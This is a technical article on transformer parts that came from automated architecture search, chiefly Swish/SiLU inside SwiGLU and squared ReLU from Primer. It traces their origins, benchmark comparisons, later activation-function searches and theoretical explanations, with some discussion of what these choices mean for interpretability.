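# Transformer components found by automated search, and how interpretability research handled them

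## The transformer block, architecture search and what interpretability reads

People design most parts of a neural network by hand. A few parts came from automated search, in which a program proposes designs, trains each one briefly and keeps those that score well. Some of these are now in widely used language models, and the best known is Swish, a smooth activation function that a search at Google found in 2017. Swish is part of SwiGLU, the feed-forward layer of most current open language models. A later search produced a transformer called Primer, which uses an activation function named squared ReLU and small convolutions inside its attention layers.

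Interpretability research tries to use a trained network's weights and internal activity to work out what it computes. Many of its methods were developed on networks with simpler parts, so a new part can make a method fail or force researchers to adapt it. Whether SwiGLU did this, and whether the cause is the curve found by search or the human-designed gate around it, depends on how the parts of a transformer fit together.

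### One token through a block

A transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. For example, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. For each token, the model looks up a vector of 2,880 numbers, which 36 blocks then update one after another. Each block consists of an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. After the last block, a matrix turns the vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total) turns the scores into probabilities.

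Each layer reads a rescaled copy of the token's vector, computes something from it and adds the result back to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's original vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Because layers read and write through linear maps, one can multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a much later one to see, up to the rescaling, how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote. Some current designs have a more complicated residual stream. The DeepSeek-V4 models, described in DeepSeek's technical report (2026), carry four residual vectors per token instead of one and mix them between layers.

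Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and in each head learned matrices turn the residual vector at a position into a query q, a key k and a value v. To update position t, the standard head compares the query at t with the key at every position j up to and including t, and converts the results into weights that sum to one:

aₜⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qₜ·kⱼ / √d)

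Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, which is 64 in gpt-oss-120b. The head uses these weights to sum the values vⱼ, and an output matrix writes the sum into the residual stream at position t. The queries and keys therefore determine where a head reads from, while the values and the output matrix determine what it copies. Elhage and colleagues showed that researchers can study the two separately.

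The feed-forward layer, which many papers call the MLP, processes each position separately. Feed-forward layers hold most of the parameters, 114.71 billion of 116.83 billion in gpt-oss-120b. In a mixture-of-experts model such as this one, each feed-forward layer has many versions with different weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token (here 4 of 128). Each expert is itself a small feed-forward layer, so the formulas below apply inside each one.

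### Neurons with and without a gate

In the plain feed-forward layer, neuron i has an input weight vector uᵢ and an output weight vector oᵢ. It takes the dot product of uᵢ with the layer's input x, passes that one number through a fixed curve φ, and uses the result to scale oᵢ. The layer adds up these contributions and writes the sum to the residual stream:

y = Σᵢ φ(uᵢ·x) oᵢ

The curve φ is the activation function. Training fits the weights, but, as Lederer (2021) notes in *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks*, people usually choose the activation function before looking at any data and then leave it fixed. It cannot be a straight line, since a stack of purely linear layers amounts to one linear map. The original transformer used ReLU, and BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 used GELU, according to the short history in *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026). The four curves that matter most for current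 language models behave like this:

| Curve | Formula | at −3 | at −1 | at 1 | at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(x, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GELU | x·Φ(x) | −0.004 | −0.16 | 0.84 | 3.00 |
| SiLU | x·σ(x) | −0.14 | −0.27 | 0.73 | 2.86 |
| Squared ReLU | max(x, 0)² | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Swish is x·σ(βx), and SiLU is the case β = 1. Swish approaches ReLU as β grows and equals the line x/2 at β = 0.

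GELU and SiLU differ little from ReLU for positive inputs. For negative inputs, ReLU returns exactly zero, while SiLU dips to about −0.28 near x = −1.3 and then rises slowly back towards zero as the input becomes more negative. A SiLU neuron with a mildly negative input therefore still produces a nonzero output.

A gated layer gives each neuron a second reading of the same input. Dauphin and colleagues introduced the gated linear unit, or GLU, in 2016: it multiplies two linear readings after passing one of them through a sigmoid. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, put this unit into the transformer's feed-forward layer and tried other curves in place of the sigmoid. With gate weights gᵢ, the layer becomes

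y = Σᵢ φ(gᵢ·x) (uᵢ·x) oᵢ

This layer is called ReGLU when φ is ReLU, GeGLU when φ is GELU, and SwiGLU when φ is SiLU. Without φ, it is the bilinear layer, the elementwise product of two linear projections of the input.

The gate adds a third weight matrix, so a gated layer with the same number of weights has fewer neurons. For a fair comparison, Shazeer cut the hidden width from 3,072 neurons to 2,048. With a residual stream of 768 numbers, both versions then have about 4.7 million weights per layer. A researcher studying individual neurons in the gated version has a third fewer to examine, but each has three weight vectors instead of two.

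The neurons also behave differently, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. A plain ReLU neuron can only add a positive multiple of its output vector to the stream or add nothing. A SwiGLU neuron can also subtract. If its gate reading gᵢ·x is 3 and its linear reading uᵢ·x is 2, its activation is 2.86 × 2, so it adds about 5.7 times oᵢ. If the linear reading is −2, it subtracts the same amount. Strong activations of one neuron can therefore have opposite effects in different contexts. Which sign counts as "positive" is arbitrary, since flipping the signs of both uᵢ and oᵢ leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged.

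If the gate reading then falls to −1 and the linear reading returns to 2, the gate is closed, and in ReGLU the neuron would write nothing. In SwiGLU its activation is −0.27 × 2, about −0.54, so it writes a little with the sign reversed. This leak through a closed gate comes from the activation curve, and GELU has it too, though its dip is shallower. Subtraction through an open gate comes instead from the human-designed product, so it also happens in ReGLU.

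### How an architecture search works

Architecture search automates trial and error. People first define a search space, the set of designs the program may try. For a feed-forward layer, the space might offer four activation functions, a gate or no gate, and three widths, which makes 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 candidates. Real spaces are usually far too large to test in full. The program trains a candidate for a short time, often at a small size, and scores it, for example by its accuracy or loss on data held back from training. A search algorithm then uses the scores so far to choose what to try next. An evolutionary algorithm copies a high-scoring candidate, changes the copy at random and drops weaker candidates from the pool. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a second network to propose candidates, making proposals like the successful ones more likely.

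The score only approximates what people want. A design that leads after a short run at small scale may fall behind in a long run at full scale, and the winner among thousands of noisy scores wins partly by luck. The search also returns an activation function or an architecture without a reason why it helps, so people have to work that out afterwards, if they ever do. The usual score doesn't measure how easy a design is to interpret, although people seldom consider this when designing by hand either.

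Searches also differ in how much they discover. A search may find a part that people had not been using, and the changes that Primer's search made to the transformer come closest to this. It may also rediscover something, as with Swish, a function that people had proposed before the search found it. The search contributed least in EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers, where it produced a small starting network and people wrote the rule for enlarging it. These distinctions are not sharp, because people define the search space and the program can only combine what they put there.

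### What interpretability researchers try to read

Elhage and colleagues compare their work to reverse engineering a compiled program, because the weights are all available but someone has to work out what they compute. The first step is to decide which unit to analyze.

Single neurons are the obvious unit to interpret. Researchers collect the texts that activate a neuron strongly, or check which next tokens its output vector makes more likely. They have a mathematical reason to expect more from neurons than from the coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting every matrix that touches it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so no single coordinate is special. The choice of activation function matters for interpretability partly because the function acts on each neuron in the feed-forward layer separately, so a rotation there would change the result.

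Still, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works tolerably well as long as few features are active at once. The residual stream is crowded, since a feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons as dimensions have written to the stream. On this view, researchers should look for directions, which are particular combinations of coordinates or neurons.

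Two tools search for such directions automatically. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a long list of features, under a penalty or limit that keeps all but a few of them at zero on any given token. A transcoder has the same form but learns to predict a layer's output from that layer's input, so its few active features stand in for the layer's computation.

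Researchers also want to know how the units work together. A circuit is a set of units and their connections that carries out a recognisable behaviour. The standard early example is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in toy models without feed-forward (MLP) layers, and acknowledged that they had had "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far". Gates and new activation functions changed the feed-forward layers, the part of the transformer that these researchers understood least.

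### Where the parts are now

Gated layers have become the default, as *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes, singling out SwiGLU. *Prox* (2026), a paper on speeding up such layers, gives Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. The baseline models in *ArchSpace* (2026), which follow the Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3 designs, also use SwiGLU. The largest open models have begun to modify it. OpenAI calls its version in gpt-oss unconventional; it includes clamping (a hard limit on values) and an extra residual connection. DeepSeek-V4 keeps the linear reading between −10 and 10 and the gate at or below 10, so no neuron's activation can exceed about 100 in magnitude. DeepSeek found that these limits removed outliers and helped to stabilise training.

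Google's Gemma models use GELU in the gate instead. Gerstner and Schütze list Gemma 2 under GeGLU, and *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) gives Gemma 3's activation as an approximate form of GELU. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) does not name the activation.

The experts in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) instead use squared ReLU. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) scales up the Nano architecture, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the Super architecture. Neither of the later reports names the activation in its architecture section, but *Training nGPT* (2026), which uses the Nemotron 3 design in its experiments, gives it as squared ReLU.

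Short convolutions appear mostly outside ordinary attention. A depthwise convolution replaces each channel's value with a weighted sum of that channel's values at the current position and a few earlier ones. Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every full attention layer. Instead of comparing each token with all earlier tokens, these layers store a running memory of the text in a matrix of fixed size. Their queries, keys and values pass through a short convolution, which spans four tokens in Qwen3.5. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) describes them then passing through SiLU, so the activation function found by search is also used outside the feed-forward layer. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) keeps the arrangement.

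The table covers open-weight models only, because the companies behind the strongest closed models do not publish these details.

| Component | Role of search | Current model families | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | Curve from a search, gate from people | Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen3 | *Prox* |
| SwiGLU | As above | Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3 designs | *ArchSpace* |
| SwiGLU with clamping | As above, limits added by people | gpt-oss, DeepSeek-V4 | OpenAI; DeepSeek |
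| GeGLU | None | Gemma 2; GELU also in Gemma 3 | Gerstner and Schütze; *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* |
| Squared ReLU | Found by Primer's search | Nemotron 3 | NVIDIA; *Training nGPT* |
| Short convolution on queries, keys and values | Primer's search added a similar one to attention | Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Next designs, in Gated DeltaNet layers | *ArchSpace*; *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* |

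## Swish: the search, its human forerunners and its path into SwiGLU

The activation function in SwiGLU comes from a search at Google Brain, which Ramachandran, Zoph and Le describe in *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017). ReLU was the default at the time. Researchers had proposed many replacements, but the gains varied across networks and datasets, and most practitioners stayed with ReLU. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le wanted a replacement that required no other changes to the network, so they searched only for scalar functions, which take one number and return one number. This excluded gated layers such as SwiGLU, which multiply two different projections of the input.

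### How the search built and scored candidates

Every candidate consisted of one or more copies of a template, the core unit. A core unit takes two inputs, passes each through a function of one variable (u₁ and u₂), and joins the results with a function of two variables (b):

b(u₁(x₁), u₂(x₂))

In a candidate with a single core unit, both inputs are the number x that reaches the neuron. In longer candidates, later units can also use the outputs of earlier ones. The researchers listed 25 one-variable functions, including x², |x|, sin x, max(x, 0) and the sigmoid, and ten ways to combine two values, including the sum, product, maximum and division. Some of these contain a number β that training adjusts separately for each channel. With the full lists, one core unit allows 25 × 25 × 10 = 6,250 combinations, many of them equivalent.

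Swish needs only one core unit. One of the ten joining functions is σ(x₁)·x₂, which becomes Swish when u₁ multiplies x by β and u₂ leaves x unchanged. People had therefore already put multiplication by a sigmoid, which is also the operation in the original gated linear unit, in the search space. The search picked one use of it from thousands of alternatives by measuring accuracy.

The researchers tried every combination in small spaces. Repeating the core unit several times produced spaces of about 10¹² functions, and for these they used a neural network, the controller, to write the formulas. The controller chose one component at a time and received each choice as input for the next. A worker machine then trained a small "child" network with the finished function, and that network's accuracy on held-out images was the controller's reward in reinforcement learning. *Efficient Search for Customized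 Activation Functions with Gradient Descent* (Strack, Safari and Hutter, 2024) gives the budget for the whole procedure as 10,000 evaluations. Swish needs only one core unit, so exhaustive search would have been enough to find it.

The child network was always ResNet-20, a small image classifier, trained for 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, so the search used no text.

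### What it found

Ramachandran and colleagues worried that the top functions might work well only in small networks, so they put eight of them into three larger classifiers. They trained each one five times, on CIFAR-10 and on the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The table gives the median accuracy in percent, with CIFAR-10 before the slash and CIFAR-100 after.

| Function | ResNet-164 | Wide ResNet 28-10 | DenseNet 100-12 |
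|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 93.8 / 74.2 | 95.3 / 77.8 | 94.8 / 83.7 |
| x·σ(βx), Swish | 94.5 / 75.1 | 95.5 / 78.0 | 94.9 / 83.9 |
| max(x, σ(x)) | 94.3 / 74.8 | 95.3 / 78.6 | 94.8 / 84.2 |
| cos(x) − x | 94.1 / 75.2 | 94.8 / 76.6 | 94.6 / 81.8 |
| min(x, sin(x)) | 94.0 / 73.4 | 95.1 / 77.1 | 94.4 / 74.3 |
| (tan⁻¹(x))² − x | 93.9 / 75.2 | 94.7 / 76.7 | 94.9 / 83.1 |
| max(x, tanh(x)) | 93.9 / 74.8 | 94.2 / 76.0 | 94.5 / 78.6 |
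| sinc(x) + x | 91.5 / 66.1 | 92.1 / 68.3 | 92.0 / 67.9 |
| x·(sinh⁻¹(x))² | 85.1 / 52.8 | 92.1 / 70.6 | 91.1 / 68.1 |

Swish beat ReLU in all six comparisons, by 0.1 to 0.9 points. The researchers counted six of the eight functions as transferring successfully, which is generous because one of the six, min(x, sin(x)), fell more than nine points behind ReLU with DenseNet on CIFAR-100. The function max(x, σ(x)) also matched or beat ReLU in all six comparisons, and it beat Swish in two of the three networks on CIFAR-100. Ramachandran and colleagues chose Swish from the search's shortlist because early experiments had suggested that it generalised better than max(x, σ(x)).

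Complicated functions did consistently worse than simple ones in the search, perhaps because they are harder to optimise, and the best functions needed only one or two core units. Most of the top functions use the raw input x directly in the final step, which combines two values, as ReLU does when it takes the maximum of x and 0. Several contain a sine or a cosine, which researchers had rarely tried in activation functions. Functions with division tended to fail because their output explodes when the denominator approaches zero.

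The larger tests used ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in a thousand classes. The paper's abstract reports that replacing ReLU with Swish raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points on Mobile NASNet-A, a small network for phones, and by 0.6 points on the larger Inception-ResNet-v2. A year of tuning and enlarging the Inception networks had raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Both Swish gains match the best of three runs with β fixed at 1, which is SiLU (74.7% against 73.8%, and 80.4% against 79.8%). With a trainable β, the gains were 1.4 and 0.5 points. The gain depended heavily on the network. It was 2.2 points on MobileNet but 0.1 on Inception-v4, where two older functions did better than Swish.

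In one experiment, the researchers trained a 12-layer transformer to translate English into German and scored it on four test sets with BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. SiLU beat ReLU on all four, by 0.1 to 0.7 points. Making β trainable lowered the score on three of them.

### The shape of the curve

Between the straight line at β = 0 and ReLU at very large β, the parameter sets how sharply Swish bends and how large the dip below zero is. Writing f₁ for SiLU, Swish with any other positive β is f₁(βx)/β, the same curve shrunk or stretched equally in both directions. The slope is

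f′(x) = σ(βx) + βx·σ(βx)·(1 − σ(βx))

SiLU's slope is ½ at zero, reaches 1 at about x = 1.28, peaks at about 1.1 near x = 2.4, and then falls back towards 1. ReLU's slope is exactly 1 for every positive input, and many people thought this was why ReLU trained well, since the training signal passes back through the neuron at full strength. Ramachandran and colleagues took the success of Swish as a sign that this property no longer mattered much, because residual connections (the additions that form the residual stream in a transformer) already let the signal through.

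The bottom of the dip is where the slope is zero. With β = 1, this condition simplifies to eˣ = −x − 1, which gives x ≈ −1.278. At that point the function equals x + 1, or about −0.278. To the left of it, SiLU rises as its input falls, so two different negative inputs can give the same output. ReLU and most other common activation functions never decrease as their input grows.

The researchers thought the dip was important. They trained a ResNet-32 with SiLU and found that a large share of the inputs to its activation functions lay between −5 and 0, where the dip is. In a Mobile NASNet-A with trainable β, the learned values spread between 0 and 1.5 with a peak near 1, so the shape of the curve varied within the network.

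This evidence is weak because it shows that networks operate in the region of the dip, but not that they benefit from the function going down and up again there. The direct test would be to remove the dip and leave the rest of the curve unchanged, which the paper doesn't do. The closest experiment is its comparison with softplus, log(1 + eˣ), which is smooth like Swish but always positive and always rising. Softplus matched Swish on Inception-ResNet-v2 and did better on Inception-v4, but it did worse on both mobile networks and much worse in translation, with 23.6 BLEU against 28.0 for SiLU on the 2014 test set. Softplus also outputs 0.69 at zero where Swish outputs 0, so the translation result may have nothing to do with the dip. The runner-up in the search, max(x, σ(x)), has no dip.

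### Two earlier derivations by hand

People had described SiLU, and had reasons for it, before the search. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, started from dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen neurons to zero. Ordinary dropout ignores a neuron's input, but they made the chance of survival depend on it. An input x passes unchanged with probability Φ(x) and otherwise becomes zero. They based Φ on the normal distribution because inputs to neurons tend to follow it. Averaging over the random choice gives x·Φ(x), which is GELU. For example, an input of 1 survives 84% of the time, so its average output is 0.84, while an input of −1 survives 16% of the time and averages −0.16.

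On this account the dip has a simple origin. Mildly negative inputs sometimes get through, and very negative ones almost never do.

Replacing Φ with the sigmoid gives SiLU. Hendrycks and Gimpel name it in their practical tips (in the paper's current text, revised in 2023) and report, without giving figures, that it performed worse than GELU but usually better than ReLU. In the same passage, they suggest x·σ(1.702x) as a fast approximation to GELU. This is Swish with β = 1.702, so the family that the search found contains a close approximation to GELU as well as SiLU itself.

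*Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2017) derives SiLU from restricted Boltzmann machines, an older kind of network whose hidden units switch on at random. A unit with input z is on with probability σ(z), and when it is on it adds z to the negative energy, a score the network assigns to each state. Its average contribution is therefore z·σ(z), and the machine's expected negative energy equals the output of a network with one layer of SiLU neurons whose output weights are all one. Elfwing and colleagues had found that such machines learned well, so they kept the function and let the output weights vary. Both derivations average over a random switch, though they began with different problems.

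Elfwing and colleagues argued that the dip in SiLU discourages large weights. The slope is zero at the minimum, so training stops changing the weights there, which they described as a "soft floor". Their experiments supported SiLU only in part. In a version of Tetris with just the S- and Z-shaped pieces, shallow networks averaged 214 points with SiLU and 191 with ReLU. But sigmoid networks scored 232, and networks using the derivative of SiLU, which the team also proposed as an activation function, scored 263. In deeper networks, the gap between SiLU and ReLU almost disappeared (217 against 215).

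Given this history, the 2017 paper's claim of discovery is too strong. Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledge that Swish with β = 1 is the same function as Elfwing and colleagues' SiLU, and the two gains in their abstract come from that case. They added the parameter β and, more usefully, a broad test. Elfwing and colleagues had tried SiLU on games, and Hendrycks and Gimpel had mentioned it in passing. The 2017 paper compared Swish with seven other functions on large image classifiers and on translation. Across nine kinds of model, Swish beat ReLU every time and GELU eight times. The search also arrived at the formula without drawing on dropout or Boltzmann machines, which is some evidence that the function is a good one, although the researchers had put its main ingredient on the list of functions the search could combine.

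### Shazeer's comparison

Swish reached language models through Shazeer, who was testing gates in the feed-forward layer. He used the base version of T5, a transformer with a 12-layer encoder and a 12-layer decoder, and trained it to fill in missing stretches of web text. The models differed only in their feed-forward layers, and he kept the number of parameters and the amount of computation equal. He fixed Swish's β at 1, which removed the search's one mathematical novelty and left the function people had proposed by hand.

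In the table, log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, so lower is better. GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of language-understanding tests, and higher scores are better.

| Layer | Gate | Log-perplexity, 65,536 steps | Log-perplexity, 524,288 steps | GLUE average | SuperGLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No | 1.997 | 1.677 | 83.80 | 72.76 |
| GELU | No | 1.983 | 1.679 | 83.86 | 72.98 |
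| Swish (SiLU) | No | 1.994 | 1.683 | 83.60 | 72.40 |
| GLU (sigmoid) | Yes | 1.982 | 1.663 | 84.20 | 73.95 |
| Bilinear (no curve) | Yes | 1.960 | 1.648 | 83.79 | 73.81 |
| ReGLU | Yes | 1.953 | 1.645 | 84.67 | 73.66 |
| SwiGLU | Yes | 1.944 | 1.636 | 84.36 | 74.56 |
| GeGLU | Yes | 1.942 | 1.633 | 84.12 | 73.96 |

Without a gate, Swish predicted text slightly worse than ReLU (1.683 against 1.677, where lower is better), and it had the lowest average of all eight layers on both GLUE and SuperGLUE. Every gated layer, even the bilinear one with no activation function, predicted text better than every ungated layer.

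In the table, adding a gate to the ReLU layer lowers the final log-perplexity by 0.032, and changing ReLU to SiLU inside the gate lowers it by another 0.009. By this rough measure, the gate accounts for nearly four fifths of SwiGLU's advantage over the ReLU layer. If the changes are made in the other order, SiLU raises log-perplexity by 0.006 and the gate then lowers it by 0.047. Shazeer trained each full-length model only once. When he repeated the shorter runs four times, the standard deviation was between 0.003 and 0.010, so either of the small differences between ReLU and SiLU could be chance, but the gate's effect is several times larger.

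*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) repeated the comparison in models of 223 million parameters. Without a gate, Swish tied the standard transformer at a final loss of 1.865, and GELU reached 1.863. With a gate, ReGLU reached 1.832 and GeGLU 1.807. These two differ only in their activation function, and the gap of 0.025 between them is larger than any improvement from changing the activation function without a gate. A smooth activation function may therefore help more inside a gate than outside one. That would favour smooth functions in general, since GELU, which did not come from a search, did at least as well as SiLU in Shazeer's gated layers.

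Swish also shows no advantage over GELU in small language models without gates. In *SG-Blend* (2025), a GPT-2-style model of about 25 million parameters had a perplexity of 52.3 with Swish and 49.5 with GELU, with one run each. This reverses the ranking from the 2017 image experiments and agrees with Hendrycks and Gimpel's remark.

Shazeer offered no explanation for why these layers work and closed his paper with the line "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". Six years later, Lyu and colleagues still described the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

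### From one table to the default

Google used SwiGLU in PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter language model of 2022, and Meta adopted it from PaLM for the first LLaMA in 2023. Meta also cut the hidden width by a third, as Shazeer had. Later Llama models, including Llama 3.2, also use SwiGLU.

Shazeer's table gives no clear reason to prefer SwiGLU over the other gated variants. GeGLU had a marginally better log-perplexity, SwiGLU a better SuperGLUE average and ReGLU the best GLUE average. Clear evidence supported using a gated layer, but developers could easily have chosen an activation other than SiLU for the gate, as Google did for its Gemma models.

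More recent work at larger scale also found that the shape of the activation function makes little difference. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) compares SiLU with ReLU in a model of 1.5 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens. The final losses were equivalent. SiLU gave slightly higher accuracy on downstream tasks but ran 0.5% slower, and it prevented the model from saving computation by skipping neurons whose output is exactly zero.

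A drawback of SwiGLU in very large models is that a neuron's activation can grow like the square of its input. SiLU is nearly the identity for large positive inputs, so this happens when the gate reading and the linear reading grow together. The squaring comes mostly from multiplying the two readings, so a ReLU gate would have it too. *PowLU* (2026) traces outliers during pre-training to this growth and proposes a replacement that grows more slowly. In models of 7.9 and 124 billion parameters, PowLU performed competitively with SwiGLU and with a clipped version of it.

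### Later searches, and whether they reached language models

Researchers kept searching for activation functions, mostly with image classifiers. Bingham (2023), in *Optimizing Neural Networks through Activation Function Discovery and Automatic Weight Initialization*, used exhaustive search and evolution to find functions that beat both ReLU and Swish on CIFAR. The best function changed with the network and the dataset, and Bingham concluded that the strength of such searches is specialisation. Language model developers would then have to run a new search on their own architecture, which takes a lot of compute if each candidate needs its own training run.

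Strack and colleagues greatly reduced the compute needed for this kind of search. Their method starts with a weighted mixture of all the available operations, adjusts the weights by gradient descent while the network trains, and drops the weakest operations until one formula remains. A search on a small GPT model took about as much compute as training that model once. Five searches produced five functions, all of which beat GELU on a set of simple children's stories. The gains shrank with model size. The best function lowered the loss from 1.943 to 1.921 in the 11-million-parameter model used for the search, and from 1.325 to 1.317 in a 65-million-parameter model. Two of the five were mixtures of ReLU and squared ReLU, the function from the Primer search. The comparison did not include gated layers.

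Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) returned to the problem in *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions*, using AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models rewrite promising programs and an evaluator keeps the best. The search began with only ReLU and could propose any Python function within a limit on computation. In a typical run it soon rediscovered Swish. This is weak evidence that Swish is a natural optimum, since the language models had presumably read about it. Later in the search, the system proposed functions that used statistics of the whole batch of examples. These scored extremely well on the small synthetic tasks used in the search but failed on real images. The 2017 search had excluded such functions by allowing only scalar ones. Vitvitskyi and colleagues tested the functions they found on images, algorithmic problems and molecules, but not on language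 models.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test on language in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*. They let the activation function be any chain of straight segments, rather than assembling formulas, and learned its shape by gradient descent on data held out from the training of the weights. They then froze the shape and trained new models from scratch with it. In a two-layer model trained on children's stories, the learned curve raised next-token accuracy from 63.7% with GELU to 64.4%. In gated layers, replacing Swish with a learned curve raised accuracy from 63.7% to 64.0%. Gains were similarly small on other text and somewhat larger on code. They do not recommend their curves for practical use because the standard functions take less computation.

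The learned curves looked like short bursts of a sine wave. Periodic terms had also appeared among the top functions from the 2017 search, and two of the best functions AlphaEvolve found were GELU with a small sine-based ripple. Although three quite different searches have now found periodic terms, the developers of the main open language models have not adopted them. Choosing a wave-like function by hand is also risky. When Teney and colleagues tried the plain sinc function, a decaying wave, accuracy fell to 47.7%, compared with 59.9% for a model with no activation function in its feed-forward layers.

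## Explanations offered since for Swish and gated layers

Researchers have since proposed explanations both for Swish and for the gate, which brought most of SwiGLU's advantage in Shazeer's comparison.

An explanation for Swish or gated layers can fit a known result, predict a new one, or lead to a better design. Fitting a known result is the easiest, because whoever constructs the argument already knows the conclusion it must reach. Researchers had arrived at the formula x·σ(x) from two different starting points before the search found it, so another way of reaching it adds little unless it also implies something testable. A better design is the most useful outcome, but it must outperform the function it is meant to improve, not just ReLU.

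### Signal propagation in deep networks

The later layers of a deep network with random initial weights can respond to two different images in the same way. This happens if the correlation between the neurons' inputs for the two images reaches 1 as the images pass through the layers. Small changes to the weights then hardly affect how well the network tells the images apart, and training stalls.

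Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2018), in *On the Selection of Initialization and Activation Function for Deep Neural Networks*, calculated how fast this happens for different activation functions, and they revised the argument in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (2019). They assumed infinitely wide layers, in which each neuron's input follows a normal distribution. The outcome then depends on the activation function and on how widely the random weights and biases vary. With small weights the correlation approaches 1 exponentially fast, while with large weights almost identical images produce very different outputs. The boundary between the two regimes, known as the edge of chaos, lies where

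σ_w² · E[φ′(√q·Z)²] = 1

Here σ_w² sets the variance of the weights, φ′ is the slope of the activation function, q is the variance at which the neurons' inputs settle, and Z is a standard normal variable.

Even on the boundary the correlation creeps towards 1, and the speed depends on whether the curve has a corner. Let γ be the remaining gap, 1 minus the correlation. When the gap is small, one layer changes it as follows:

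ReLU: γ → γ − 0.30·γ^(3/2)

Smooth curves: γ → γ − γ²/β_q

The number β_q is larger for curves that bend less. If the gap is 0.01, a ReLU layer removes 3% of it, and a layer with a smooth curve removes 1% divided by β_q. After l layers, the gap is roughly proportional to 1/l² for ReLU and 1/l for smooth curves, so doubling the depth leaves about a quarter of the gap for ReLU and half for smooth curves.

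This account implies that Swish's advantage over ReLU should grow with depth. Hayou and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Swish reached 94.5% accuracy and ReLU 94.0% in a network of 5 layers, compared with 97.1% and 91.5% in a wider network of 40 layers. People already knew that Swish often beat ReLU, but the dependence on depth was a new prediction, and the results supported it. The main experiments in the 2019 paper used other smooth curves. With 200 layers, ReLU reached 93.6% on MNIST, tanh 97.2%, and ELU, which equals x for positive inputs and eˣ − 1 for negative ones, 97.6%.

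The 2019 version narrowed the claim about SiLU. The 2018 version had stated that Swish meets all the conditions under which making the random biases smaller can slow the loss of information as much as desired. An appendix to the 2019 version proves that for SiLU the boundary disappears when the biases are small but not zero. The slower 1/l rate still holds wherever the boundary exists. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) computed the boundary for Swish and trained 40-layer networks at 21 points along it, with no loss of accuracy at any of them.

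Hayou and colleagues also used the theory to modify SiLU. For small biases, β_q is larger when the activation function's second derivative at zero is 0. SiLU's is ½, so they cancelled it by adding (e^(−x²) − 1)/4. In 70-layer networks on MNIST, the modified function did better than SiLU, especially early in training. This is the clearest case of an explanation of Swish leading to a better function, although the test was small and used an easy dataset.

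The theory explains less about language models. It describes untrained networks built from plain stacks of layers, and its results for smooth curves leave out the residual connections and normalisation that transformers use. It favours smooth curves in general, so it gives no reason to choose SiLU over GELU. It also fits poorly with Shazeer's results for ungated layers, where models using SiLU predicted text slightly worse than those using ReLU.

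### Two derivations that soften a switch

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, start from the fact that ReLU returns the larger of two numbers, u and 0. Suppose that a neuron's input vector came from one of two equally wide clusters, one centred on the origin and one on the neuron's weight vector. Given the input, the probability of the second cluster is σ(u), where u is the neuron's usual weighted sum with its bias. Choosing the more probable cluster, and outputting u for the second and 0 for the first, gives ReLU. Averaging over both clusters gives

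σ(u)·u + (1 − σ(u))·0 = u·σ(u)

which is SiLU.

The parameter in Swish comes from mixing the two procedures. Let t be the weight placed on the second cluster, and choose t to maximise

λ·t·u + (1 − λ)·H(t)

where H is the entropy, which is largest when the two clusters get equal weight. The best choice is t = σ(λu/(1 − λ)), so the output is Swish with β = λ/(1 − λ). Setting λ to ½ gives SiLU. One idea thus produces the whole family that the search had found, and the same step turns max-pooling, a common operation in image networks, into a known softer version.

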